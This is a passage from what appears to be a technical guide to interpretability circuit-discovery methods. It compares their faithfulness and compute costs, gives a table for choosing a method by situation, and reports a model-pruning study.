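CD-T found none of the known heads but had the highest faithfulness when everything outside the circuit was set to zero. Twelve of its top 15 units were MLPs, which Wang and colleagues hadn't investigated, so the lack of overlap doesn't prove CD-T wrong. ACDC scored low partly because the comparison forced its result into a fixed number of units.

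Smaller units didn't take noticeably longer to score. In Llama 3.2 1B, EAP took 82 seconds to score whole heads and MLPs, and 77 seconds to score about 1.2 million attention channels and MLP neurons. The extra time goes into interpreting the larger number of units.

For new tasks, CircuitKIT can build prompt pairs from a spreadsheet. The user writes one template for the clean prompt and another for the corrupted one, and the software fills them in and discards pairs whose two prompts differ in length. In one test on harmful requests, it kept 265 of 334 pairs. Finding and testing a circuit with those pairs in a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 4.5 minutes. The software can also check beforehand whether the model usually gets the answers right, which avoids wasting computation on a task the model can't do.

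If the user has only clean prompts, CircuitKIT can create corrupted ones by swapping names or other words. This may fail on chat prompts or safety-related requests, which may contain nothing suitable to change. CircuitKIT's licence allows research use but not unrestricted commercial use.

### Choosing by situation

| Situation | Where to start | How to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| One behaviour with easy matched prompts and no dictionary | EAP-IG or RelP on heads and MLPs | Patch the highest-ranked edges |
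| One behaviour without natural matched prompts, in a model with public transcoders | Attribution graphs for several prompts | Change the main features in the original model |
| The same, but without transcoders | Neurons ranked with RelP, or IBCircuit | Ablate the chosen units on new prompts |
| Why a head attends to a particular token | ACC++ | Remove the signals from the running model |
| What a feature connects to across many prompts | Virtual weights | Test prompts on which both features are active, then patch |
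| Many behaviours in one model, with people reading every node | A shared dictionary | Patch a sample of edges from each circuit |
| A model with only a few hundred edges | Patch every edge | Patch in both directions |
| A new research model that people should be able to read | Weight-sparse training | Predict its mistakes on new inputs |

In most of these cases, a method that takes little compute narrows the search and patching checks the result. A researcher might use EAP to rank GPT-2 small's edges on 100 prompt pairs, then patch the top 500 on the same pairs. The ranking takes the equivalent of 400 forward passes and the patching takes 50,000. Together, that is less than 2% of the 3.2 million needed to patch every edge.

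Patching the top 500 edges reveals false alarms but not important edges that EAP ranked too low. To look for those, the researcher can patch 500 edges chosen at random from the rest, which takes another 50,000 passes. If none of them has a noticeable effect, we can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.6% of the remaining edges do. That could still be 190 edges, which is a lot compared with a typical circuit. It's therefore worth sampling more heavily where gradients often fail, such as the first MLP and the edges from the embedding.

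Weights can narrow the search in a similar way. A feature in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B has 409,600 possible inputs from earlier transcoder features. Patching each of them on 100 prompts would take 41 million passes, but patching the 100 with the largest virtual weights would take 10,000. Some of the 100 will be interference. Small virtual weights can matter too, so the researcher should add the features that contribute most on real prompts and look separately for features that keep the target switched off.

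If the aim is to change a model, the best test is to make the change and measure the result. Seth and colleagues used ten ways of ranking components to decide which 30% of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to remove, then tested the reduced model on yes-or-no questions. The rankings with the highest faithfulness in patching tests tended to leave the model less accurate (a rank correlation of −0.78). The model kept 57% of its original accuracy with EAP-IG's ranking and 99% with IBCircuit's. This was one model and one task, but it is a good reason to test accuracy after removing components instead of relying on a circuit's faithfulness score.
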